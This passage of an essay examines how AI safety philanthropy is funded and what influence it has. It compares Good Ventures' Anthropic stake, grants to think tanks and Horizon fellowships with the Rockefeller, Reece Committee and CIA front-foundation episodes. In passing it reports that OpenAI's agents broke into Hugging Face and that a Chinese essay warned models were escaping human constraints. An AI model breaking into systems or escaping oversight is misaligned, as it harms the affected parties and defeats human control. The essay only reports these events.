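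Critics have offered their own figures. In a social media post calling for a congressional investigation, Bass (2026) claimed that Good Ventures held more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock and that this was most of its portfolio. If the foundation's other assets had stayed at the $7.94 billion in the older tax figures, the shares would be just under half of the total. No established outlet seems to have confirmed either claim.

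The value of the shares is uncertain, so the table shows the incentive at several possible values. It compares a 1% change in the shares' value with the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. The last column assumes that the nonprofit spends 4.8% of its assets a year, as Good Ventures did in 2023–24, when it made $377 million in charitable payments.

| Assumed value of the shares | Gain from a 1% rise | Gain as a share of 2025 AI safety grants | Extra giving per year |
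|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | 3% | $0.5 million |
| $5 billion | $50 million | 14% | $2.4 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | 28% | $4.8 million |

On the middle assumption, a 1% rise in Anthropic's share price adds about 14% of the 2025 AI safety grants, or seven weeks' worth, to the nonprofit's wealth. The figure falls to 10% if the grants are put at the nearly $490 million that Davis, in Jacobin, counted for long-term risks. The shares can move by much more than 1%. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* that the company went public at $1.5 trillion and ended its first day of trading at $1.75 trillion. A holding worth $5 billion at the offering price would have gained more than $800 million that day, over twice the AI safety grants for all of 2025.

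So the financial interest is large compared with the grants, but that doesn't show that it influences them. The couple cannot keep the gain, and their nonprofit will probably spend it over many years. On the table's assumptions, a 1% rise pays for only $2.4 million of extra giving a year, less than 1% of the 2025 AI safety grants.

It is also hard to tell which grants would raise Anthropic's share price. Strict rules on advanced AI could slow the company's growth and lower the price, so a donor who cared mainly about the price would have good reason not to fund people who demand such rules. Licensing might instead protect Anthropic from new competitors, as Raji argued, and a reputation for safety might win it customers. Nobody can say with confidence which effect would be larger. In any case, a single grant is unlikely to noticeably change the value of a company worth more than $1 trillion.

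Moskovitz has also spoken against Anthropic's immediate financial interest. On the day the company went public, he told the New York Times, "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," and added that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. But his nonprofit still gains if Anthropic succeeds without slowing down.

### Rockefeller's company and Moskovitz's shares

Rockefeller had a much stronger incentive than Moskovitz. His family controlled the coal company and could keep its profits, and its managers plainly wanted a settlement without the union. Moskovitz owned a small part of Anthropic, had no vote on its board, and has given up any personal profit from selling. The evidence is also uneven. Rockefeller too looked fairly detached until Walsh's commission opened his files and read his letters, while today's critics have had to rely mainly on public records and journalists.

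Another difference is that the Rockefeller Foundation paid King to study labour relations while he advised the family's company on its own strike. There is no sign that Open Philanthropy paid a researcher to solve a problem for Anthropic. Muehlhauser comes closest to King's position, with roles at both the funder and the company. But Anthropic listed its directors publicly, while the extent of King's work for Rockefeller came out only after a subpoena.

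The outside check is weak in both cases. A state could in theory have repealed the Rockefeller Foundation's charter, but it had no regular way to examine a conflict of interest. Today foundations must list their investments in their tax returns, and the law limits how much of a company they may own. Neither rule requires a grantmaker to stand aside from decisions that affect a relative's employer.

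The couple could do more to answer the objection by naming the nonprofit, publishing the size of its holding and saying when it plans to sell. An early sale would end the financial conflict but would not change the friendships and marriages. It would also leave less money for charity if the shares kept rising, and a donor who thinks in terms of lives saved per dollar will be reluctant to accept that.

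### Who will pay the people who assess Anthropic

Gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff may soon matter more than Moskovitz's shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. The fund would hold about $75 billion at the offering price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) adds that the founders' pledges are not binding and that Anthropic matches some employees' gifts by up to three to one.

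If 1% of the founders' pledge went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.12 billion, more than three times what Coefficient Giving committed to it in 2025. Some of the groups that receive such money are likely to test Anthropic's models, investigate its accidents or advise governments on how to regulate it. Their staff could then be judging the company's safety while being paid by donors who became rich from its shares.

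Philanthropy already pays for this kind of work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers worked at OpenAI's premises for six days, according to TNW. Coefficient Giving had awarded Redwood about $36.6 million in November 2025. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, defended the arrangement by saying that government would not move as fast and that, with AI companies, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He also said that the American and British governments' AI safety institutes had struggled to keep staff.

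That is a good reason to pay outside investigators, but it leaves open who should pay them. The Hugging Face investigation is also a poor test of independence from Anthropic, because donors with Anthropic shares would lose nothing from a report that embarrassed OpenAI, a rival. A better test would be a damaging report on Anthropic by a group that depended on Anthropic's staff for money.

Bass argues that METR already fails this test because its funders' wealth rises and falls with Anthropic's value. In Bass's account, a network of groups spreads alarm about AI, Anthropic presents itself as the answer, and the growing value of its shares pays for more alarm. But Bass does not identify any METR finding that the money influenced. Bass also assumes that alarm about AI raises the value of Anthropic's shares, when it could just as easily lead to laws that lower it.

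The money could bias the field without anyone asking for a favourable report. Most people who work at Anthropic presumably think it is better for a careful company to build advanced AI than to leave it to others. They may in good faith prefer to fund groups that share this belief, such as those that design tests for new models, over groups that want Anthropic to stop. Only the first kind would then grow, even if every researcher reported honestly.

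The strength of this effect depends on how much the donors agree, and they may not agree much. Huamani recounts that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Other employees may share that view and give to the company's critics. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, according to Pollard, so there is little evidence yet about what they will support.

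TNW also warns that if the value of AI companies collapses, so will the budget for checking them, perhaps just when they are cutting corners to survive. This is not very persuasive as a point about the total amount of money, because Redwood's grant was about one three-thousandth of the founders' pledge. Even after a fall of 90%, the founders could easily afford many such grants. The greater danger is that they would not want to make them. Their promises are revocable, and a critical report would be least welcome when the company was already in trouble.

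The Rockefellers' practice after 1915 suggests some partial remedies. Anthropic's donors could give to an independent fund that has critics of the company among its directors and chooses the assessors without consulting the donors. The fund could pay assessors several years in advance, so that one who published a damaging result would not lose the next year's budget. Coefficient Giving could play this role, and Berger insists that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But its main donors' nonprofit holds billions of dollars in Anthropic shares, so a fund with no such holding would be better.

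## Do funders decide what a field believes? The 1950s investigations and AI safety research

A donor with no shares in any AI company would still decide which AI safety research gets money. If one donor supplies much of a field's funding for long enough, researchers may drift towards the questions that donor finds interesting, and newcomers may assume the field naturally centres on those questions. Political scientists use the term "agenda-setting" for influence over which questions people study or debate. This differs from telling researchers what to conclude. In the early 1950s, two committees of the House of Representatives looked for both kinds of influence by foundations. The first largely cleared the foundations, and the second accused them of undermining American society.

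### What the Cox Committee asked

The House created the first committee in April 1952 under Eugene Cox, a Georgia Democrat, mainly to find out whether foundations were paying for "un-American and subversive activities". According to its *Final Report of the Select Committee to Investigate Foundations and Other Organizations* (1953), the committee sent questionnaires to more than 1,500 organisations, interviewed over 200 people and heard about 40 witnesses. It complained about having less than six months for the work, though it returned about a third of its $75,000 budget.

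The House Select Committee to Investigate Foundations' *Questionnaire Submitted by the Select Committee of the House of Representatives* contains many questions about Communists. The committee told each foundation to define "subversive", list everyone it had funded since 1935, and say whether it checked recipients against the attorney general's list of subversive organisations. But the committee also asked whether a foundation that pays for research should indicate the conclusions in advance, withdraw the grant if the researcher reaches different ones, or suppress findings it dislikes. That question would suit any funder today. The committee also asked whether the foundation tried to support people with divergent views on controversial subjects.

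The first question is about whether funders control researchers' conclusions, and the second is about whether they set the research agenda. A foundation could answer "never" to the first and still fund only one school of thought.

### A mostly favourable verdict

Cox heard and approved the first half of the draft report two days before he died on 24 December 1952. His colleagues concluded that "on balance the record of the foundations is good". They believed that Communists had tried to infiltrate foundations and had captured a few small ones. Their most embarrassing example was Alger Hiss, a former State Department official convicted of perjury over Soviet espionage, who had been president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Even there, the committee found no official act by Hiss that helped the Communist cause. It objected to 81 of the more than 2,000 fellows of the Guggenheim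 Foundation, which supports artists and scholars.

The committee noticed that the fear of foundations had reversed since the Walsh hearings. Critics in 1915 expected foundations to serve wealth and reaction, while critics in 1952 thought foundations had become enemies of capitalism. The committee thought neither fear was justified.

The most interesting question on the committee's list was whether foundations, by giving and refusing money, had moved the "center of gravity" of colleges outside the colleges. Well-informed people had raised this, but the committee said it did not know enough "to hazard a view".

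The committee mainly recommended that foundations report publicly on their grants. Its draft bill would have required them to disclose each year whom they had funded, how much they had given and for what purpose. Donors' names would have gone to the tax authorities but not to the public. Congress did not pass the bill. Carroll Reece, a Tennessee Republican on the committee who had missed some of the hearings, added a note to the report suggesting that the next Congress continue the inquiry.

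### The Reece Committee's case against the foundations

The next House had a Republican majority, and in 1953 it gave Reece his own committee. He opened by promising to explain how Communism and socialism were financed in the United States, and spoke of evidence of a "diabolical conspiracy", according to Time magazine.

His research director, Norman Dodd, presented the staff's case at the first hearing, on 10 May 1954. Dodd (1954), in *The Dodd Report to the Reece Committee on Foundations*, covered six months of staff work. The committee's general counsel, René Wormser, later wrote a book about the investigation. Wormser (1958), in *Foundations*, reprints the majority's findings, which turn the staff's complaints into roughly this argument:

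1. A few large foundations supply much of the money for American social science.
2. They pass part of it through intermediaries such as the Social Science Research Council, and the same small group of professionals runs both.
3. These professionals prefer surveys and statistics to the study of principles, and the resulting research treats morality as relative and society as something for experts to redesign.
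4. Schools and government then follow the experts, and the country moves towards collectivism.

The evidence came from staff reports and a handful of critical witnesses, including four academics. The sociologist A. H. Hobbs cited Alfred Kinsey's Rockefeller-funded studies of sexual behaviour as research that only looks scientific. The Harvard Crimson's *Private Foundations Charged With Subversion of Morals* reports that another witness complained that in *An American Dilemma*, a study of race funded by the Carnegie Corporation, Gunnar Myrdal saw too much that was shoddy in American society. David Rowe of Yale criticised a $250,000 group project on the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in nineteenth-century China. The majority thought the same money could have paid ten or more scholars to work independently.

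These examples show that some scholars disliked some well-funded research, but not how common such research was among thousands of grants or what the researchers would have studied without the money. Wormser admitted that foundations differed too much for anyone to describe them all from a selected few.

The weakest step in Dodd's argument was the last, which held the foundations responsible for a "revolution" in American government that began in the early 1930s. Dean Rusk, the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, replied that Dodd had ignored the Great Depression and two world wars. In his statement, quoted in Time's *We Pay Our Way*, Rusk also pointed out that voters and both parties had kept many of the changes.

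### Why the foundations never answered in person

Wayne Hays, an Ohio Democrat on the committee, tried to disrupt the hearings. Wormser counted 246 interruptions during 185 minutes of testimony by Aaron Sargent, a San Francisco lawyer. Hays asked Sargent whether he believed in astrology, accused him of perjury and walked out with the other Democrat, Gracie Pfost, which left too few members to continue. He also objected to the staff's research on Kinsey and threatened to oppose the committee's budget unless the research stopped. The staff gave him the file, and he locked it in his safe.

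Wormser was not neutral, but he quotes enough of the transcript to show that Hays behaved badly. Hays also had a reasonable complaint that witnesses were attacking people who were not there to reply, and he wanted to hear Sargent in private for that reason.

Wormser had planned to hear the critics first and then a dozen organisations, including the Rockefeller and Ford foundations. Of these organisations, only the Social Science Research Council testified. Its president, Pendleton Herring, appeared on 16 June. Hays quarrelled with the chairman and the committee's lawyers during Herring's questioning the next day, and the majority ended the hearings, although the next witness had already handed in his statement. The large grantmaking foundations therefore had to defend themselves in writing.

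Wormser blamed Hays for this, while Time wrote that the foundations had been "denied their day in court". Hays made orderly hearings almost impossible, but the majority chose to publish findings against organisations it had not heard. When the Rockefeller Foundation asked to comment on a draft, the majority called the idea "intolerable arrogance".

The three Republicans signed the report in December 1954, 18 days after the Senate condemned Joseph McCarthy for his conduct as an investigator, as Philanthropy Daily notes. The two Democrats dissented. The majority wanted full public access to foundations' tax returns, more tax inspectors and a limit, perhaps 10 to 25 years, on how long grantmaking foundations could exist. Congress passed no law as a result. Byrnes (2004), in *Private Foundation's Topsy Turvy Road*, places the report in a series of hostile inquiries that led up to the 1969 tax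 law, and lists the Cox report among the documents in which foundations "sought refuge".

The committee set out to expose the influence of money over scholars, but its investigation may still have affected research. The Rockefeller Foundation ended its support for Kinsey's work in 1954. It had other reasons to do so, but the investigation probably contributed to the decision.

### The plot and the power of the purse

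In the end, the majority dropped the claim of a diabolical conspiracy and reported "no conclusive evidence" that the concentration of power among foundations had come from a conscious plan.

The majority argued in the report that a large foundation can "propel researchers in selected directions" by designing some projects and refusing others. This is the report's better claim, because it doesn't require a conspiracy. Suppose foundations prefer surveys. A young sociologist sees that colleagues who run surveys get grants, learns to run them, and wins a grant and then a chair. Twenty years later the foundation asks this professor which young sociologists are promising. Nobody has told anyone what to find, and everyone involved may be honest, but sociologists who use other methods have had harder careers.

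Rusk answered that the balance between empirical studies and general principles was an ancient intellectual question, which no foundation "can or should referee or decide". This is not quite convincing, because a foundation that receives more proposals than it can fund has to choose among them, and thousands of such choices add up to a decision, even if no one intended it. Rusk was more convincing when he added that Congress had no business deciding the question either. Even the Reece majority agreed that Congress should not dictate research methods.

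Later historians have taken the claim about methods more seriously than the claim about socialism. Mark Solovey, in *Shaky Foundations* (2013), described how the armed forces, the Ford Foundation and the new National Science Foundation all encouraged social science that resembled natural science. His account supports the idea that patrons shape a discipline, but it also makes it hard to blame the private foundations in particular, since generals and civil servants with different aims liked the same kind of work.

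Rockefeller charities adopted intermediaries as a safeguard after the Walsh hearings, but by 1954 the Reece Committee's majority was citing them as evidence of control. An intermediary can protect a researcher's conclusions by keeping the donor at a distance, but if every donor relies on the same intermediary, a narrower range of researchers may get funded.

### Who shaped the ideas of AI safety

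The charge that David Sacks and others make against AI safety donors also has a weak and a strong form. The weak form infers a plan from shared donors and phrases, which do not prove one. The strong form is that a field with so few funders will tend to grow in the directions they favour, and here the AI case looks more serious than the one Reece investigated. The House Select Committee to Investigate Foundations estimated that about 1,000 endowed foundations held $2.6 billion, of which Ford and Rockefeller had some $800 million, or 31%. By one count, a single funder supplied about 72% of AI safety philanthropy in 2025, though its own figures imply a share of 22% to 37% for 2024. The comparison is loose because the older figure covers every charitable subject and measures assets, not grants.

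The field's central ideas are older than Open Philanthropy's funding. Campos and Schiff trace many of them to two small organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. Their members wrote most of the influential early work. They thought that giving a very capable AI system human values would be extremely hard, and that AI might at some point improve very suddenly. Only a minority had a background in technical AI research, so critics worried that their concepts would not fit real systems. Yet researchers still use many of their terms, such as "alignment", for making a system pursue the goals people intend, and "corrigibility", for a system's willingness to let people correct it.

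These ideas already existed when Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, so it could only select them and help them grow. Earlier donors had already done some of this. Peter Thiel, then the institute's lead donor, met the founders of the AI company DeepMind through Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, and became the company's first investor.

*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examined how the field keeps its ideas in circulation. It looked at web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions, and argued that these activities reinforce one another. A student might discover the subject on a forum, get career advice from a group with the same outlook, and then apply for a grant from people who read the same forum. This is similar to the story of the young sociologist, except that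 the process can take two or three years. The paper studied these activities closely but had no comparison group, so it could not show what the field would look like with different funders.

Campos and Schiff also repeat the charge, made by the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". They attribute this partly to the rationalists, a community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings and values quantitative reasoning and blunt argument. That culture would probably have existed without large donors, but far fewer people would have had paid jobs in it.

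One of the competitions is good evidence on how far the funder's influence goes. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its staff's minds about how soon human-level AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Several of the winning essays argued for less alarm. One concluded from interest rates that investors did not expect AI to transform the economy soon, and another argued that AI systems were unlikely to deceive their makers by default. A funder trying to control conclusions would probably not have given prizes to these essays. But Open Philanthropy had chosen both questions, so nobody could win by arguing that bias in hiring software mattered more.

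### The grants to three think tanks

Funders' power to set an agenda affects policy more when they fund think tanks, because officials treat think tank staff as neutral experts. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* lists grants from Open Philanthropy to three think tanks.

| Think tank | Grants up to October 2023 | How it described its independence |
|---|---|---|
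| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021 | Chooses its own projects and recommendations |
| RAND | $5.5 million in April 2023 for risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity | Has strict rules against influence by any funder |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | Several grants, including one in 2020 for the work of the researcher Paul Scharre | Takes no institutional positions and accepts money from many sources |

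CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, whereas RAND was a large institution with many government contracts. RAND could have survived the loss of Open Philanthropy's $15.5 million, although its work on AI risk might not have. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, later worked in the Biden White House and then took over RAND.

The Cox Committee's question is a fair test of their statements. There is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy told any of the three what to conclude, cancelled a grant over an unwelcome finding or suppressed a report. If it had done so repeatedly, one of the dozens of researchers who have worked on these grants would probably have complained by now.

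A funder also has two easier ways to influence a think tank. It can decline to renew a grant, which needs no explanation, or choose people whose views it already knows. Scharre and Matheny both later argued for licensing advanced AI. The grants may have had nothing to do with that, since a person who already worried about AI was more likely both to apply for such a grant and to favour licences. In that case the money changed no one's mind, but it gave people who held those opinions more staff, more reports and more invitations to testify. CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, appeared alongside RAND's Jeff Alstott at the Senate hearing on AI's long-term risks, so a senator who wanted a second opinion on Alstott's evidence would have heard it from another Open Philanthropy grantee.

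The rules the think tanks described protect a researcher who has already started on a subject, but do little about how the subject was chosen. CNAS came closest to acknowledging this when its spokeswoman said that it takes money for purposes "in keeping with its mission". Many purposes would fit the mission of a national security think tank, and the donor chooses among them.

### Complaints from inside the movement

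Some of the most detailed criticism of the funders comes from effective altruists who share their fear of AI. They complain that nearly everyone who awards AI safety grants learned the job inside the movement. One of these critics looked up the careers of staff at five of the largest funders and found nobody who had previously awarded grants at a conventional foundation.

The critics also object to how grantmakers choose projects. Many ordinary foundations and public agencies publish a scoring sheet showing how many points each achievement is worth, and some also publish the scores. AI safety funders mostly rely on their staff's judgement. Because they cannot measure the risk of an AI catastrophe, a grantmaker can favour the projects they like for years without discovering that those projects were useless. One alleged result is too much academic research and too few people to lobby for the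 ideas it produces. This criticism is hard to reconcile with the charge that the same donors run an overbearing political operation.

Scoring sheets would let outsiders see a funder's agenda and argue with it, but they would not necessarily broaden it. A funder that awards 30 points for "relevance to catastrophic risk" has written down its preference without changing it, and applicants will learn to tailor their proposals to the sheet.

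Open Philanthropy's staff have answered that they fund people who criticise both the AI companies and the funder. Sceptics in the movement reply that the donors' tolerance matters more than the staff's, and suspect that applicants avoid criticising Good Ventures in public for fear of being refused a grant. No one has measured how often this happens, and an applicant's silence could mean either fear or contentment. Reece's staff had the same difficulty with professors who they believed were afraid to speak.

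### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

If donors control the agenda, their favourite subject should displace other subjects. In a 2023 Politico article, Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian claimed that this was happening in Congress. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, rejected the claim in the same article, saying that analysts "can, and should" discuss catastrophic risks together with other effects of AI.

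Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested a version of the claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose hypotheses after seeing the data. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then reported how much various risks of AI concerned them.

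Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about immediate harms, which already worried them much more. The sample was large and the result was consistent, so this is good evidence against the idea that frightening stories simply distract the public. It is weaker evidence about the effect of hearing such stories for years, because the participants read a few headlines and answered straight away.

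It also cannot settle the argument about Congress. A person can be very anxious about both extinction and biased software, but Congress has limited time. A Senate committee with time for one hearing has to pick a subject, and a senator's only technology adviser has to pick a bill to work on. Attention to one subject can then displace another, even if every voter cares about both. Research funding falls somewhere between worry and congressional time. Grants for AI safety need not reduce grants for AI ethics, but a talented graduate student who accepts one is no longer available for the other.

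Congress's record gives the critics only modest support. Chuck Schumer's allies on AI each had a Horizon fellow, but only one of the nine closed forums he held on AI in the autumn of 2023 was about catastrophic risk. Others dealt with work, elections, privacy, copyright and the use of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. In May 2025 the Take It Down Act addressed an immediate harm by making it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The proposal to license AI developers, which alarmed Raji, has not become law.

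On the other hand, Congress has not passed a broad law on bias or privacy either, and these were the harms Raji most wanted it to deal with. Industry opposition and disagreements between the parties are enough to explain that, since Congress had failed to pass a general privacy law for many years before anyone in Washington worried about rogue AI. Showing crowding out would require finding hearings or bills that an office dropped to work on catastrophic risk, and Bordelon's critics did not name any.

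Rival funders have also become more active. In October 2025 ten foundations, led by MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years for work on AI's effects on people and society. That is about $100 million a year, compared with the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. The money funds different kinds of work, but scholars who study AI's present harms now have another place to apply for grants.

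### The same fear without the donors' money

By the end of 2026, many people who had never needed a grant from Open Philanthropy were voicing similar concerns about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. In November 2026, according to Forbes Australia, he told an audience in Toronto that nobody knew how to keep superintelligence under control. That month *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement from his office on 30 November.

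The Chinese essay is the strongest of these examples. It is implausible that an American foundation pays for the party's theory journal, and its editors have little reason to adopt a Silicon Valley fashion. Britain is a weaker example. Politico reported in 2023 that researchers with ties to effective altruism largely dominated the British government's work on advanced AI, so a later prime minister may have inherited advisers and institutions that the movement had already influenced.

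People who took no money from the donors may still have adopted ideas the donors funded. Chinese officials and Canadian professors can read Bostrom, and the idea of a machine that resists correction reached both groups through a literature that a few donors supported when hardly anyone else would. So the spread of the fear does not show that donors had no influence on the agenda, and if anything, it is what we would expect if they had set the agenda successfully.

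Fear of AI has spread to places that effective altruist donors cannot reach, which counts against the claim that it depends on their money. An artificial concern should fade where there is no funding to sustain it. A cause with rich donors can still address a real problem, as the Rockefeller Foundation's work on yellow fever did.

### Choosing the questions and choosing the answers

Critics of AI safety funding are largely right that funders set the research field's agenda, but they have not proved the same about Congress. A single funder has paid for much of the field's growth since 2015, chosen proposals by its own judgement and favoured a particular family of questions. The Reece majority, at its best, described the same practice among the foundations it investigated, and the incentive was similar, since both sets of funders were pursuing a belief about the public good. The check on funders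 is probably weaker now. A social scientist whom Ford turned down in 1954 could try Carnegie, Rockefeller, the armed forces or a university, while an AI safety researcher whom Coefficient Giving turns down has had fewer places to go. That is changing as other donors arrive, but if most of them made their money at Anthropic, the field may exchange one concentrated source of funding for another.

None of this means the funder chose the wrong questions. The loss of control over AI needed study before it was fashionable, and a more representative set of funders might well have ignored it. But while concentrated funding let one organisation spot a neglected danger, it would also let that organisation overlook the next one.

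There is much less evidence that funders control researchers' conclusions. Open Philanthropy paid prizes to people who thought its fears exaggerated, and its critics have not shown that it told grantees what to conclude, cancelled grants over unwelcome findings or suppressed reports. The Reece Committee also found little evidence of such control, despite its subpoena powers and hostile staff. Walsh's investigators found more in 1915, but they had Rockefeller's letters. The most useful records today would be the funder's renewal decisions, because they would show whether grantees who published unwelcome results were less likely to get a second grant. Coefficient Giving could release these voluntarily, with the names removed.

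## Is the source of the money hidden? The CIA's front foundations and today's disclosure

The professors who disliked the kind of research the Ford Foundation supported in 1954 knew that Ford was paying for it. Members of the National Student Association, a federation of American student governments, did not know who was funding their organisation. From 1952 to 1967, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) secretly supplied most of its budget, largely through foundations that looked like ordinary charities. Former congressman David Skaggs suspects that paying congressional fellows through Horizon also hides where the money comes from.

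### How a conduit worked

A conduit is an organisation that passes on money to hide its source from the recipient or the public. The CIA's first attempts to use conduits were crude. *Hearts and Minds* (Warner, 1999), an internal CIA history that the agency later declassified, describes how three men drove the student association's executive secretary to an isolated spot outside Madison, Wisconsin, in 1950. They told him that "the government" would pay for the association's delegates to a congress in Prague, and that two rich men would pose as the donors. He then travelled to Chicago with a colleague who knew nothing of the arrangement to ask the two men for the money.

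The CIA needed a better cover story for larger sums, because few people would believe that one anonymous donor was so generous. The CIA's *Trial and Error*, a chapter of the same history, describes how the agency set up dummy foundations and often placed a real foundation between the dummy and the recipient. A 1966 CIA study explained that this suited democratic membership groups because they had to assure their members and critics that respectable private donors supported them. A U.S. Senate committee under Frank Church, which investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, quoted the study in its final report.

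Reporters later reconstructed one such chain, from 1964:

1. The CIA controlled the Price Fund of New York, a foundation that existed mainly on paper.
2. The Price Fund gave $6,000 to the Sidney and Esther Rabb Charitable Foundation in Boston, a real charity.
3. The Rabb Foundation gave the National Student Association $6,000 to pay off a debt.

This payment was small compared with the $405,791 that the association received in 1965 from the Foundation for Youth and Student Affairs, which the association's officers also identified as a CIA intermediary (Burke 1967, *How Patman Expose Died*).

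Only the association's president and its international vice president knew of the CIA's role. Each year the agency briefed the new officers and had them sign a secrecy agreement. Richard Helms, the CIA's director, told a House committee in 1967 that the agency had "simply turned money over" and made no effort to guide the association, but the Senate committee found that the CIA had used summer seminars to spot promising students and promote them for office. It also found that in 1957 the CIA had told a student at a Moscow youth festival to report on Soviet counterintelligence and buy a piece of Soviet equipment.

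The secrecy also troubled the foundations. Dean Rusk, who had just left the Rockefeller Foundation to become secretary of state, complained in February 1961 that foundations were sometimes embarrassed to find the CIA subsidising the same projects. Allen Dulles, the agency's director, replied that he had discussed the matter with a Bureau of the Budget official and was waiting to hear back. According to the CIA history, he never gave the administration a fuller answer.

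### How it came out

Wright Patman was investigating foundations as tax shelters when he learned, almost by accident, that the CIA was using one. In August 1964, while he was looking into the J. M. Kaplan Fund, a real foundation that the tax authorities suspected of fraud, a tax official told him privately that the CIA used it. Patman asked the agency for details. An officer visited him, left one question unanswered and promised to return with more information, but Patman never received it.

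On 31 August he announced in open session that the fund had been a CIA conduit. He also named eight other funds, including the Price Fund, that had given the first fund almost $1 million between 1961 and 1963, according to the newspaper report *Fund Called CIA 'Conduit'* (1964). A few hours later his subcommittee met CIA and tax officials in private and dropped the subject. The agency stopped using the eight funds, and the Internal Revenue Service restricted public access to their files. One senior CIA officer concluded that the agency should keep using foundations as cover, but "more professionally and extensively".

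It was too late for that, because much of the evidence was on public tax forms. Since 1957 foundations had filled in a form with two parts. The first part listed the gifts a foundation had received, and only the tax authorities could see it. The second listed the grants it had made, and anyone could read it. Some real foundations filled in the form wrongly and named the CIA's dummy foundations in the public part. The CIA's grants were also unusually large and concentrated in the small field of international activities, so one suspicious grant led to others.

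Philip Sherburne, the student association's president, wanted to end its relationship with the CIA but needed other money to do so. According to The Harvard Crimson, he broke his secrecy agreement and told Michael Wood, his chief fundraiser, about the relationship. Wood told *Ramparts*, a left-wing magazine, whose reporters confirmed much of his story by matching payments such as the two of $6,000. The association admitted the relationship in February 1967, before *Ramparts* published *A Short Account of International Student Politics and the Cold War* (Stern, 1967) in its March issue. Newspapers followed the same leads and exposed dozens more groups within a week. The Virginia Quarterly Review put the eventual number of direct and indirect recipients at more than 225.

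The Senate committee later counted the grants of more than $10,000 that 164 foundations made between 1963 and 1966. The count left out Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie, and the Rabb grant was too small to be included. At least 108 of the 700 grants, or 15%, included CIA money, as did nearly half of those for international activities.

### What ended and what continued

President Lyndon Johnson appointed a three-member committee that included Helms and was led by Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state. Katzenbach later testified that Johnson created it partly to head off a full congressional investigation. After 43 days, the committee recommended that federal agencies give no "covert financial assistance or support, direct or indirect" to American educational or voluntary organisations, and that the government find a way to support their work abroad openly.

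Johnson (1967), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Report*, accepted the first recommendation on 29 March and ordered every agency to follow it. He promised only "serious consideration" of the second and referred it to a new committee under Rusk. The State Department's *Report to the President of the Committee on Overseas Voluntary Activities* records that the covert payments had stopped by the end of 1967. Rusk's committee praised the work those payments had funded and proposed a public commission that would give private groups about $25 million a year for work in developing countries. Nothing came of the proposal. According to the CIA history, Congress did not create an open funding channel until 1983, when it established the National Endowment for Democracy.

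The ban still let the CIA secretly pay commercial companies and international organisations based abroad. Before the deadline, the agency also gave some groups large advances, which kept them going for up to two years. A footnote in the report, which appears in full in Cater's *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Cater) to President Johnson*, allowed exceptions for overriding national security reasons if the secretaries of state and defense both approved. It allowed none for educational, philanthropic or cultural groups.

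The ban's largest gap was that it covered organisations but not the people in them. In 1976 the CIA was still using several hundred academics at more than 100 American colleges and related institutes, for tasks such as making introductions and writing propaganda for use abroad. At most of these places, only the academics involved knew about the arrangement. The Senate committee found that the agency had obeyed the 1967 ban, but pointed out that the ban was neither a statute nor an executive order. The committee still advised against a law on the use of individuals, because it thought such a law would be unenforceable and would intrude on universities.

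### Is Horizon a conduit?

On paper, the route from Moskovitz to a Senate fellow looks like the 1964 chain, because the money passes through at least one other organisation before it reaches the fellow.

The Price Fund and Horizon have little else in common. The Price Fund existed to disguise a payment, while Horizon recruits, trains and places people who need an employer. Open Philanthropy published its first grant for the fellowship and the names of the first fellows. The fellows and the offices that take them know who the employer is, whereas the student association's leaders deceived their own members. The direction also differs, since the CIA was a government agency secretly influencing private citizens, who were supposed to be able to criticise the government. Open Philanthropy is a private body that pays people to work for the government.

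The incentive to hide the source of the money is also weaker, but it exists. The student association was useful to the CIA only while foreigners believed it was independent, so disclosure destroyed its value. A Horizon fellow can be just as useful to a senator after everyone knows who pays. But a senator might rather host a "Horizon fellow" than one whose title included the name of a billionaire or a controversial movement. Skaggs did not show that anyone chose the arrangement for that reason.

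His complaint is fairer if it is about the effort needed to find the donor. A voter who meets the fellow in a senator's office has to learn that Horizon pays the salary, then who funds Horizon and whose money that funder spends. All of this was public in 2023, but few voters would have looked for it.

### What a citizen can find out

| Question | What is public | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
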